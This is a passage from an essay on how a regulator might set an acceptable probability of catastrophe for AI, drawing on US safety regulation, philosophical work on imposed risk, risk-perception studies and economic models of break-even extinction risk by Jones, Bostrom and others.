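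Graham proposes changing the law to allow "risk trading", under which a company could ask its regulator for permission to replace a required measure with one that saves more lives. Congress allowed a limited version in 1996, when it let states accept some cancer risk from radon in drinking water in exchange for larger reductions in radon in indoor air. EPA was slow to implement it.

A different reply is that money left with companies and households also saves some lives. People pay for regulation out of their incomes, and poorer people spend less on their health. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimate that a rule raises mortality overall once it costs more than about $99 million per life saved, with a range from $75 million to $123 million. (Cost is only one of the ways in which a safety rule can kill. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of fuel economy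 standards, which may make cars less safe.)

Earlier researchers compared people's incomes with their death rates and got a much lower cutoff of $8 million to $26 million. That is probably too low, because illness also reduces income. Broughel and Viscusi instead start from the value of a statistical life and the share of extra income that people spend on health. In round numbers, if $10 million of private spending on health saves one life, and people spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health, then a rule that takes $100 million from them leads to one additional death.

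The evidence that income affects mortality is mixed. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning reduced the chance of dying, while another found no effect on adult mortality. In 1992 the White House budget office held up an OSHA rule on air contaminants because the rule might lower incomes and so cause more deaths than it prevented. OSHA is not allowed to weigh costs against benefits, but this test compares deaths caused with deaths prevented. Congress's auditors objected that the budget office had shown only a correlation between income and mortality, and that the method was a form of cost-benefit analysis anyway.

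If the $99 million estimate is roughly right, it supports the reformers' case only against the most expensive rules. Suppose the town cancels its $4.5 million wall and nobody buys detectors with the money. Higher incomes would save about 0.045 lives a year, but 0.09 would be lost without the wall. Cancelling the wall therefore loses more lives than it saves unless somebody redirects the money. The same goes for any rule that costs less than about $99 million per life saved. Broughel and Viscusi found that nine recent EPA air pollution rules passed their test on average estimates, though they doubted those estimates.

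### How much inconsistency remains

The 60,200 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many lives regulators waste, but some of the inconsistency is real. EPA did issue a rule on benzene from waste operations, which Tengs's NCPA report lists at $19 million per life-year. Even if discounting inflated that figure by a factor of four and the choice of analyst inflated it by another factor of twenty, the rule would still cost about $240,000 per life-year. That is roughly a thousand times the cost per life-year of the sickle cell tests that a fifth of black newborns were not getting.

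Hazardous-waste cleanups are another example. Graham cites a review of 145 sites in the federal Superfund programme, of which only 44 cost less than $100 million per case of cancer prevented. Cleanups have other benefits, but these would have to be very large to bring the cost close to what other agencies spend. The libertarian *Cato Handbook for Congress* attributes such costs to statutes that often stop agencies from considering cost at all. This explanation fits the evidence from American law that political and legal accidents explain many of the differences between regulators.

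Yet Graham concedes that the estimated benefits of life-saving rules over the previous 15 years justified their overall costs. A small number of rules, such as those on soot, accounted for most of the benefits.

### One price for a life and many levels of risk

Equal cost per life does not determine how much a regulator should spend. Spending could be consistent at a cutoff of $10,000, $100,000 or $600,000 per life-year, and Tengs marked all three as efficient. To choose among them, she turned to economists' estimates of what people pay for their own safety, which ran from $3 million to $7 million per life. Agencies have used similar values. In 2008, according to Graham, EPA often used about $6 million and other departments $3 million to $5 million, within official guidance of $1 million to $10 million.

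As a basis for an AI risk limit, this price per life has an advantage over a limit borrowed from aviation or nuclear power, because its rationale applies to every industry. If regulators should respect what people will pay for safety, they should do so whether the danger is chlorine or software. Using one price for every hazard raises democratic and moral objections, but at least the price doesn't depend on how one statute happened to be written. The tenfold range in the official guidance is also small compared with the differences in cost per life between actual rules.

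But a price per life does not fix a limit on risk, because the risk a regulator accepts also depends on the cost of reducing it. At $10 million per life, the depot's regulator would not require a wall that costs $4.5 million a year, and would accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a burst. If a cheaper design cut the wall's cost to $800,000 a year, or about $9 million per life saved, the regulator would require it and accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance. The tolerated risk would fall tenfold even though the chlorine, the town and the value of a life had not changed.

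Regulators who followed the reformers' standard perfectly would therefore still tolerate very different risks from different hazards, because some hazards are cheaper to control than others. This weakens the case for treating differences in tolerated risk as a sign of arbitrary regulation. The reformers can also give an AI regulator only a price per life saved, not a tolerable probability of catastrophe. To derive that probability from the price, the regulator would need to know what each safeguard costs and how far it lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

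## Why democratic regulation may differ from hazard to hazard

The reformers' standard values every prevented death equally, whatever the cause. Many philosophers and lawyers disagree because they think citizens can have good reasons to pay more to prevent a death from a leaking chemical plant than a death on a ski slope. They think a democracy may act on those reasons even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. If they are right, some differences in American law that seem accidental reflect real differences between hazards, which weakens premise 2 of the argument against borrowing.

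### Who imposes a risk on whom

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000) argues that it matters a great deal whether people take risks, run them or impose them on others. His example is a polluting factory. The country's economic gain may exceed the total damage to health, but the neighbours bear all of the damage and receive only a small share of the gain. Weighing total risks against total benefits can justify the factory because the totals don't show who bears the risks and who receives the benefits.

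Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right (one that stronger reasons can override) not to have others put their health or property at risk. Barring exceptional cases, others should override this right only when the exposure is in the exposed person's own interest. Under this proposal, a factory owner has to justify exposing Ms Smith, who lives next door, to a risk, and cannot justify it by citing a stranger's profits.

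Hansson's argument could justify the second wall at the chlorine depot even at $50 million per life saved, if the chlorine mostly benefits people who live elsewhere. But it doesn't provide a numerical risk limit, because nearly every industry puts somebody at risk who gains nothing from it, and Hansson doesn't say how small a risk must be before the right stops mattering.

Hazards that kill equally often can also differ in how much people consent to them and control them. A skier chooses the slope, can slow down and gets all the enjoyment. Someone who lives downwind of a plant may not know about the risk and can avoid it only by moving. Workers are somewhere in between, which is a partial defence of OSHA's fairly lax benchmark for the workplace.

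In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues more generally that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees, so no single price can express how much a life matters in every setting. A miner may accept a dangerous job to support a family, and an economist who treats the extra pay as the price the miner puts on survival misunderstands the choice. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling also argue against pricing lives. They hold that a risk people choose differs morally from an equally large one that a company imposes on them, and that counting deaths and dollars leaves out this difference.

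Even Starr, the engineer who proposed an upper bound for nuclear risk, thought a democracy should do more than count expected deaths. As Khlaaf and Myers West recount, he associated that practice with autocracies, where the social cost of an accident is proportional to its expected harm and the decision becomes "rather automatic". This seems too strong, since voters could elect a government that promised to save as many lives as possible, though they could also elect one with other priorities.

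However, the people reformers would save with the same money may not have consented to their risks either. Newborns who were not screened for sickle cell disease had no more choice about their disease than the neighbours of phosphorus plants had about radiation. The main difference is that a company caused the radiation, whereas the disease occurred naturally. That may justify some extra spending, but in Tengs's example the radiation controls cost more than 20,000 times as much per year of life saved as the screening.

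### What people fear and what they accept

In 1969 Starr tried to measure how such features affect the risks people accept. He compared the risks and benefits of common industries and activities, on the assumption that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between them by trial and error. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report his two conclusions:

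- Acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity that brings twice the benefit may carry eight times the risk.
- People accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit.

A factor of 1,000 would cover many of the differences the reformers complain about. But using it to defend existing tolerances would be circular, because Starr assumed that society had got them about right.

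In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Participants rated 30 activities and technologies for risk or benefit, and said how much safer each would have to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. They scored each one on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, controllable and new its risks were. Two underlying dimensions explained most of the pattern in these scores. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The other was how unfamiliar and poorly understood the risk was.

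Slovic and colleagues found that the more dread a hazard evoked, the more strictly laypeople wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings of risk mostly followed expected deaths. Laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths are fairly similar to the technical estimates, but their ratings of "risk" differ from experts' because they also take account of things like catastrophic potential and the threat to future generations.

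Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed, and dread had become more important. The main difference for regulation concerned benefits. In 1978 people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they thought more beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups of participants, but in the new study there was no significant relationship.

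Some of the answers are hard to reconcile with any theory of consent. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average considered the current risk from them about acceptable. They rated skiing the most voluntary item, yet wanted it to be seven to twelve times safer. With so few participants, a few extreme answers may have affected the skiing figure. But participants agreed less about how much safer each activity should be than about how risky it was. People's fears are therefore fairly stable, but a regulator setting a limit needs to know how much risk they will tolerate, and their stated tolerances are not stable.

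It is also unclear whether regulators should follow these fears at all. *Risk within reason* argues that society puts too much weight on unlikely but conspicuous risks, such as trace carcinogens and terrorism, and too little on voluntary ones, such as cars and diet. It adds that people demand extravagant protection when they don't share in its cost. This objection is stronger against dread as a reason for stricter regulation than against consent or fairness. A fear can be mistaken, but the factory's neighbours bear a risk for other people's benefit whether or not they fear it.

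### Many deaths at once

One common proposal counts an accident that kills N people as N^a separate deaths, with the exponent a above 1, so that one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total. With an exponent of 1.2, a burst tank that kills 1,000 people at the depot counts as about 4,000 deaths. The second wall then costs $12.6 million per weighted death instead of $50 million, still above the regulator's $10 million limit. With an exponent of 1.25, the cost falls to $8.9 million, so the regulator orders the wall.

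It makes some sense to use an exponent above 1, because a disaster that kills a tenth of a town may also destroy the families and institutions that would have helped the survivors recover, while the same number of scattered deaths would not. But this doesn't determine whether the exponent should be 1.2 or 1.25.

Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based only on the number of deaths would capture how societies react. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody immediately, and they expected few if any later cancer deaths, but it damaged the whole American nuclear industry. They suggested that people also respond to what an accident reveals about future trouble. If so, an AI accident that killed few people could matter a great deal to the public, even though it would barely count toward a limit on deaths.

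### Comparisons between risks that are not alternatives

Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, names ten errors that are common in public debates about risk. Judith Curry (2013), a climate scientist, reproduced much of the essay in a blog post of the same title. The error that bears most directly on borrowed limits is the "sheer size fallacy":

1. People accept risk X.
2. Risk Y is smaller than X.
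3. Therefore people should accept Y.

When people decide whether to accept exposure to a chemical, the useful comparison is with other chemicals, or with methods that need none. In Hansson's example, people are told they must accept the exposure because it is less likely to kill them than lightning. That comparison doesn't help with the decision, because nobody can choose lightning instead of the chemical. People also rarely accept a risk by itself. They accept it together with its benefits, so a smaller risk with no benefits can be worse overall.

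An AI developer would commit this fallacy by arguing that its model must be acceptable because it is less likely to cause a catastrophe than a natural pandemic is. Hansson also lists the converse error. If a regulator rejects an aircraft design because its chance of catastrophic failure exceeds one in a billion per flight hour, it doesn't follow that every AI model with a higher chance of catastrophe is unacceptable.

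The reformers mostly avoid the sheer size fallacy because they compare what different measures cost per life saved, and two measures are alternatives if one budget could pay for either. In his 2000 talk, Hansson raised a different objection to them, calling uniform safety standards for all sectors a technocratic dream because safety decisions are part of larger ones. Traffic safety, for example, depends on how a community plans its roads, and workplace safety is tied to labour law. This is a good reason to let different bodies make the decisions, but a weaker reason for them to ignore each other's costs.

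Several of the other fallacies Hansson identifies concern who should decide about risks, and how. Scientists can measure how dangerous something is, but whether to accept the danger also depends on values. When experts and the public disagree, the experts may be wrong. Weighing risks against benefits doesn't require putting a price on risks, since people often choose without pricing their options; Hansson doesn't know whether he would prefer $8,000 or a better maths mark for his child. A regulator who waits for more information may never act, because there is nearly always more to learn. Curry adds that each fallacy has a converse. For example, it would be just as wrong to assume that the public is right whenever it disagrees with experts.

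### How consistent voters produce inconsistent laws

A legislature can contradict itself even if none of its members does. Suppose three legislators agree that they should adopt a safety rule if its cost per life saved is less than the value of a life. They disagree about both numbers and vote on three propositions.

| | Value of a life | Cost of the rule per life saved | "A life is worth at least $10 million" | "The rule costs less than $10 million per life" | "Adopt the rule" |
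|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | $12 million | $6 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislator B | $12 million | $15 million | Yes | No | No |
| Legislator C | $4 million | $6 million | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | | | Yes | Yes | No |

Each legislator is consistent, but the majority holds that a life is worth at least $10 million and that the rule would save one for less, and still rejects the rule. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that many other voting procedures have the same problem. No procedure can guarantee consistent results for every group of consistent voters if it counts all voters equally, reaches a verdict on every proposition, and decides each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

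The legislature could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two numbers and letting the results decide the rule, or by voting only on the rule. The rule would pass under the first procedure and fail under the second. An outsider who inferred the legislature's risk tolerance from its rejection of the rule would therefore learn little about what any member thinks a life is worth.

This defends the legislators, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to base an AI risk limit on their decisions. According to the argument from consent and fairness, tolerances differ because hazards differ. The voting example shows that tolerances could differ even if the hazards were alike and everybody reasoned well. It therefore supports premise 2, since a difference caused by the order in which legislators consider proposals reflects no morally relevant feature of the hazard.

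### Judgments that change on comparison

Defenders of unequal regulation usually assume that citizens would stand by the differences if they saw them. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) tested a similar assumption about punishment. They recruited 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas, and gave each a short account of a lawsuit against a company that had caused either a physical injury or a financial loss. The plaintiff had already won $500,000 in compensation. Some participants said how many dollars the company should pay as punishment, and others rated how severe the punishment should be. Participants then compared their case with a case of the other kind and judged the second case too.

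The median award for an injury case, averaged over three such cases, was $1 million when participants saw the case by itself and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. The same pattern appeared when participants said how much they would pay towards public causes. They offered more for health causes, such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers, when they compared them with environmental causes, such as protecting coral reefs.

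Sunstein and colleagues explain that people judge a case against others of the same kind, just as they call an eagle large and a cabin small, though the cabin is bigger. They suggest that legislators and regulators do this too. When they wrote, an employer who committed a serious safety violation faced a fine of up to $7,000, while someone who illegally imported a wild bird faced up to $25,000. Each maximum looked reasonable beside the same agency's other penalties, and apparently nobody had compared penalties across agencies.

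People might reject the existing pattern of risk tolerances if they saw all of it, which makes those tolerances harder to defend as the will of the people. But the experiment concerned punishment, not acceptable risk. Comparing cases also made participants take more account of the difference between an injury and a loss of money, rather than treat all harms alike. People who compared hazards might likewise keep some unequal tolerances and even make others more unequal. Sunstein and colleagues accept Heinzerling's argument that two risks of the same size may deserve different amounts of attention, but they want regulators to compare the risks before deciding that a difference is justified.

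In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a government must act on a single coherent set of principles, even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right. He called this requirement integrity. It rules out "checkerboard" compromises, such as a law that permits abortion only for women born in even years, even though such a law would give each side part of what it wants. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, starts with the case at hand and works outwards, ignoring the boundaries between areas of law where they have become arbitrary.

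Integrity allows different limits for different hazards as long as one principle explains them all. A government could hold, for instance, that limits should be stricter where the people at risk neither consent nor benefit. But that principle can't justify why EPA put a dollar value on deaths from soot in 2024 and stopped in 2026, because people had no more choice about breathing soot in one year than in the other.

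Dworkin applied integrity more strictly to people's rights than to policies that pursue collective goals, so a defender might reply that safety spending is only policy. But anyone who relies on Hansson's right against exposure to risk cannot make that reply. If people have such a right, a government that protects some people less than others owes those with less protection a reason.

Sunstein and colleagues think their results support Dworkin, because decisions that make sense within their own areas can make no sense together. They doubt anyone could make the whole legal system coherent and would settle for correcting the worst anomalies.

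### What the features of AI risk imply

Premise 2 is therefore too sweeping. Some unequal tolerances have a moral basis, even if politics, procedure and narrow comparisons explain many others. An AI regulator can thus choose between precedents by asking which existing hazards share the features that justify strict treatment.

Catastrophic AI risk has nearly all of these features. Most people who would die in an AI-assisted epidemic never agreed to the risk and could do little to avoid it. The harm could be global and irreversible, and AI developers receive far more of the profits than most of the people they expose to the risk. Nuclear power is the closest match among the 30 items that Fox-Glassman and Weber studied. Participants rated it the most dreaded and the least controllable, and almost as catastrophic as commercial aviation. That is a reason to start from nuclear limits instead of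 OSHA's benchmark for workers.

A regulator can cite differences between the hazards to defend a stricter limit for AI than for nuclear power, but would need another reason for the exact figure, because the available multipliers disagree. On Starr's figures, an involuntary risk should be 1,000 times smaller than a voluntary one of equal benefit. But his cube rule allows a technology with ten times the benefit to carry 1,000 times the risk, so a developer who promised benefits that large could cancel that adjustment. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such effect of benefits. The extra weight for mass deaths is also uncertain. If an event kills a million people, raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 makes each death count about 16 times as much as a single death, while a power of 1.25 makes it count about 32 times as much.

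## Calculating a limit from costs and benefits

A price per life doesn't determine a tolerable probability of catastrophe, partly because it leaves out what people gain by taking the risk. Some economists and philosophers include that gain by weighing the chance of an AI catastrophe against the benefits of AI. If this works, a regulator can calculate a limit without a precedent and doesn't need to know why Congress or the courts tolerated other risks.

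### The break-even risk

Suppose an AI system will either kill everyone, with probability p, or make everyone richer. Let u(now) be the value of a year of life today and u(after) its value with the AI, and count death as zero. Using the AI is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × u(after) ≥ u(now)

so the highest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − u(now) / u(after).

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) sets the formula's utility scale using a value of a statistical life of about $10 million. A 40-year-old American might live another 40 years, which makes each year worth $250,000, or roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. This ratio sets u(now) at 6, meaning that people would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year of life.

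The value of u(after) depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. The table shows the break-even risk for a tenfold rise in consumption, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

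| Relative risk aversion | Utility | u(after) | Break-even risk | Break-even risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 8.30 | 28% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

At a risk aversion of 2, utility can never exceed 7. Someone who takes the risk of developing AI could lose 6 units of utility and gain at most 1, so even unlimited wealth justifies at most a 14% risk of death. Logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and much of the economics literature assumes a risk aversion above 1.

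The value of life also matters, but less. At a risk aversion of 2, halving u(now) to 3 raises the break-even risk from 13% to 23%, and doubling it to 12 lowers the break-even risk to 7%.

### Jones's two models

In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. Each year of use adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction. As people get richer they have more to lose, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. The threshold is ten because that is the ratio of growth to risk.

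With logarithmic utility, people stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and they have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk, and at 3 they accept 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only five. Nobody should start, because a year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption. Jones acknowledges that the 1% and 2% are made up. This matters a lot because, with logarithmic utility, the difference between them changes the accepted risk from one in three to none.

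The other model has a single risk of extinction at the start, and compares a future with AI to a future without it. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it, or becomes infinite at once. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
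|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, the 4.9% is well below the 13% from the simple formula, mainly because people get richer without AI too, only more slowly. If the economy didn't grow at all without AI, Jones's model would give about 12%.

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, longer lives change the result far more than infinite wealth does. Extra wealth is worth less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year, apart from discounting. A regulator who used the 29% or the 26.5% would therefore be relying mostly on a medical forecast. With nearly logarithmic utility, infinite wealth matters more than longer lives.

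### Safer AI later instead of no AI at all

All these cutoffs compare AI now with no AI ever. A regulator who rejects a dangerous system this year can still approve a safer one later, and then people lose only the benefits of the years in between. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if it lowers the risk, but leaves the option of waiting out of the models.

It is easy to add to the simple formula. Suppose D years of safety work would remove the risk entirely, and people discount the future at a rate r. The years of waiting make up a share 1 − e^(−rD) of the value of the future, and the break-even risk shrinks to that share:

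p*(wait) = p* × (1 − e^(−rD)).

Jones's baseline has a combined rate of 2% a year for discounting and mortality, so a five-year wait loses 9.5% of the future's value. With this wait as the alternative, the break-even risk falls from 28% to 2.6% with logarithmic utility, from 13% to 1.2% at a risk aversion of 2, and from 8% to 0.7% at a risk aversion of 3. If a 1% risk would remain after the wait, the break-even risk at a risk aversion of 2 rises from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

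This difference could easily decide a real case. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a risk aversion of 2, both levels of risk are acceptable if the alternative is no AI, but unacceptable if five years of work would make AI safe.

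A regulator would also usually decide on one model, not on AI as a whole. If a model would permanently raise consumption by 1%, and a year's delay would make it safe, the break-even risk at a risk aversion of 2 is about 1 in 31,000.

Houlden's 2024 extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds the option to pause for safety work. The original results on pausing contained a coding error. In the corrected results, from August 2025, some pause is optimal for certain settings. With an earlier timing model, described in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

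The effect of a delay on safety is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. Gan's scenario uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if a lab develops AI at full speed over 18 months. The lab could reduce that chance to 8% if it first devoted all its computing power to safety and then used part of it to develop its models, but its customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This result holds even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes, but if it is much less productive, achieving the same protection could take years.

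### Waiting while people die

Delaying AI does more harm if AI would greatly extend lives, because some people will die during the wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built the most detailed models of this trade-off. His models include only people alive now.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it, and would have about 1,400 with it if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). This is the break-even formula again, with years of life in place of utility.

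Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch. Each year of delay carries about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, so people should wait as long as the reduction in risk from another year of safety work outweighs the harm from the delay. His equations imply that they should launch once the risk has fallen to the following levels.

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Risk at which to launch |
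|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

The acceptable risk falls by a factor of almost a hundred, even though the value of life and the benefits of AI are the same in every row. Most of the waits are short. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, people should wait 2.6 years. Adding discounting, a better quality of life and some risk aversion doesn't change the pattern much. With these additions, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concludes that if the risk starts at 50% or more and halves every year, launch should wait until it has fallen to about 4%.

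If safety research would go fastest on a finished system, Bostrom's models often favour finishing the system sooner and then pausing for months or a few years before launch. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Many of the paper's results do favour speed, but they depend on somebody being able and willing to stop at the right moment. Bostrom also says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

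The calculation also favors different launch dates for different people alive today. The old and the sick have less time to wait, so Bostrom expects them to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy do. Many of the young might reasonably refuse a limit that settles this conflict by using average life expectancy.

### Counting future people

In the simple formula, giving weight to future generations does not change the acceptable risk. If AI either kills everyone or enriches everyone permanently, each extra generation increases the expected loss and the expected gain in the same proportion. The number of people cancels out of Jones's simpler model for the same reason.

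Future people do affect the break-even risk when the alternative is to wait. The more the distant future counts, the smaller the share of its value that is lost by waiting a few years. At a risk aversion of 2, lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.1% reduces the break-even risk for a five-year wait from 1.2% to 0.065%, or about 1 in 1,500.

Jones finds a similar effect even without the option to wait, because the economy grows anyway. As discounting disappears, the acceptable risk falls to zero, even for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting can push the acceptable risk above 90%, since the longer lives of all those future people now count for more. That result again assumes that people get AI now or never. If a safer AI could extend lives a decade later, nearly all future people would still benefit. (A duty to future people might also limit the risk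 directly, without a calculation of this kind.)

### Catastrophes that upset the calculation

The economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that some outcomes would be so disastrous that cost-benefit analysis should not apply to them, however unlikely. The argument is known as the dismal theorem.

The utility function 7 − 1/c shows how this can happen. Jones assigns extinction a utility of zero. But if an AI disaster left survivors with a hundredth of today's consumption, their utility would be −93, and the break-even risk for a tenfold gain would fall from 13% to 0.9%. With a thousandth, it would be 0.09%. The limit approaches zero as the survivors get poorer. Unless the probability of such poverty falls fast enough as its severity increases, the expected loss is infinite and no risk is acceptable.

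William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman assumes societies are so risk-averse that they would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny risk, as Bailey recounts in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction?*. Weitzman's assumption also implies that extreme poverty is vastly worse than extinction, which is hard to believe. An analyst can avoid both problems by setting a floor below which utility cannot fall, but the choice of floor affects the risk limit.

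Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck raised a different problem in 2015. Analysts usually assess one catastrophe at a time, but according to the American Economic Association's summary of their article, each potential catastrophe is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking. Even if each of five catastrophes is worth averting by itself, society might do best to avert only three.

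Decisions about which catastrophes to avert depend on each other, partly because paying to avert one leaves people poorer. Suppose each of five programmes takes 15% of remaining consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, the fifth programme reduces utility by nearly twice as much as the first. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Pindyck and Martin (2017) extended the model from lost consumption to lost lives and again found that the decisions depend on each other. An AI risk limit that ignores pandemics and nuclear war could therefore be wrong even if its assumptions about AI are correct.

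### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer, rather than whether to use it at all. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person.

In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, and spending could eliminate at most half of that risk. Returns diminish, and spending a full year's national output would achieve only half of the possible reduction. Jones finds that the country should still spend 15.8% of its output on the problem each year for a decade, even if future generations are ignored. If one future generation as large as the present one is counted too, the figure rises to 29.5%.

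Jones then varied the uncertain inputs across ten million simulations. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The model also gives the risk that remains after the best level of spending, which is 0.67% in the baseline case, 0.39% if the initial risk is half as large, and 1.2% if it is twice as large. A regulator could call these figures tolerances, but they depend on the initial risk and, like the risk accepted at the depot, would change whenever safety became cheaper.

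Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more modest case, using the methods American agencies already apply to roads and pollution. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

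1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the total comes to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes even if future generations are given no weight. The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which the authors judged rather than measured. But the package would still break even at 0.06 points, and they consider 0.5 more realistic.

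This is good evidence that a government could justify much more spending on catastrophic risk by its usual standards. It is less useful for setting an AI risk limit, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and a government that bought every worthwhile measure would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was low enough for a developer to go ahead.

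### Where the inputs come from

Some of the calculation's inputs come from regulators, although it was supposed to avoid precedent. Jones takes the $10 million from values that EPA and the Department of Transportation use. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of the department's $7 million to $16.5 million range and the highest discount rate that the White House budget office tells agencies to try. At the 2% rate that EPA has also used, their $646 billion would be about $1.04 trillion.

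A borrowed price for a life is still easier to defend than a borrowed risk limit. The American figures rest mostly on the extra wages workers earn in dangerous jobs, and an analyst could use that evidence even if no agency had ever adopted a price. Shulman and Thornley also chose values that make their conclusion harder to reach, so a critic who thinks those values too cautious has no reason to reject the result.

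This evidence is poorly suited to extinction, though. Studies of the value of life typically concern changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, and a worker's pay reflects the danger to that worker, not to everyone the worker knows. To extend these findings to a 10% chance that everybody dies, Jones has to assume a particular utility function, and changing the function moves the result from 28% to 8%.

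Whose preferences should count is equally open to dispute. The figure of 6 describes the average American. If everyone shares the utility function 7 − 1/c, a person who consumes half as much would accept a 26% risk for a tenfold gain in consumption, compared with 13% for the average American. Poorer countries might therefore reasonably want a looser limit than rich ones, although one catastrophe would kill people in all of them.

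Some critics would object to the calculation itself. Under the simple formula with a risk aversion of 2, an AI that was certain to kill one person in ten would be acceptable if nobody knew in advance who would die and the survivors' consumption rose tenfold. Jones concedes that the models treat this as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people think extinction is worse. Hansson thinks people have a right not to be put at risk by others, so in his view the survivors' gains would not justify the deaths in either case.

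Defenders of the calculation can reply that a regulator has to make these choices anyway, and that a formula makes them visible. Someone who rejects a 2% discount rate can replace it and see how much the limit moves, whereas a limit borrowed from aviation has no inputs about AI to adjust. Changing the inputs also shows which disagreements matter most. Doubling the value of life roughly halves the break-even risk, while replacing "never" with "five years later" divides it by ten.

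This is a good reply to the charge that a computed limit is arbitrary in the same way as a borrowed one, but it doesn't produce an agreed limit. The break-even risks in this section run from 1 in 31,000 to 97%, a factor of about 30,000, and a developer who wanted a loose limit could choose assumptions that produce one. Much of that range comes from asking different questions, such as whether to release one model or whether to have AI at all, and a regulator can remove that variation by specifying the decision. Evidence could narrow other inputs, especially how much a year's delay would improve safety. The remaining inputs, such as the weight of future people and whether one person's gain can justify another's risk, are moral choices that calculation can't settle.

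## Deriving a limit from duties to future generations

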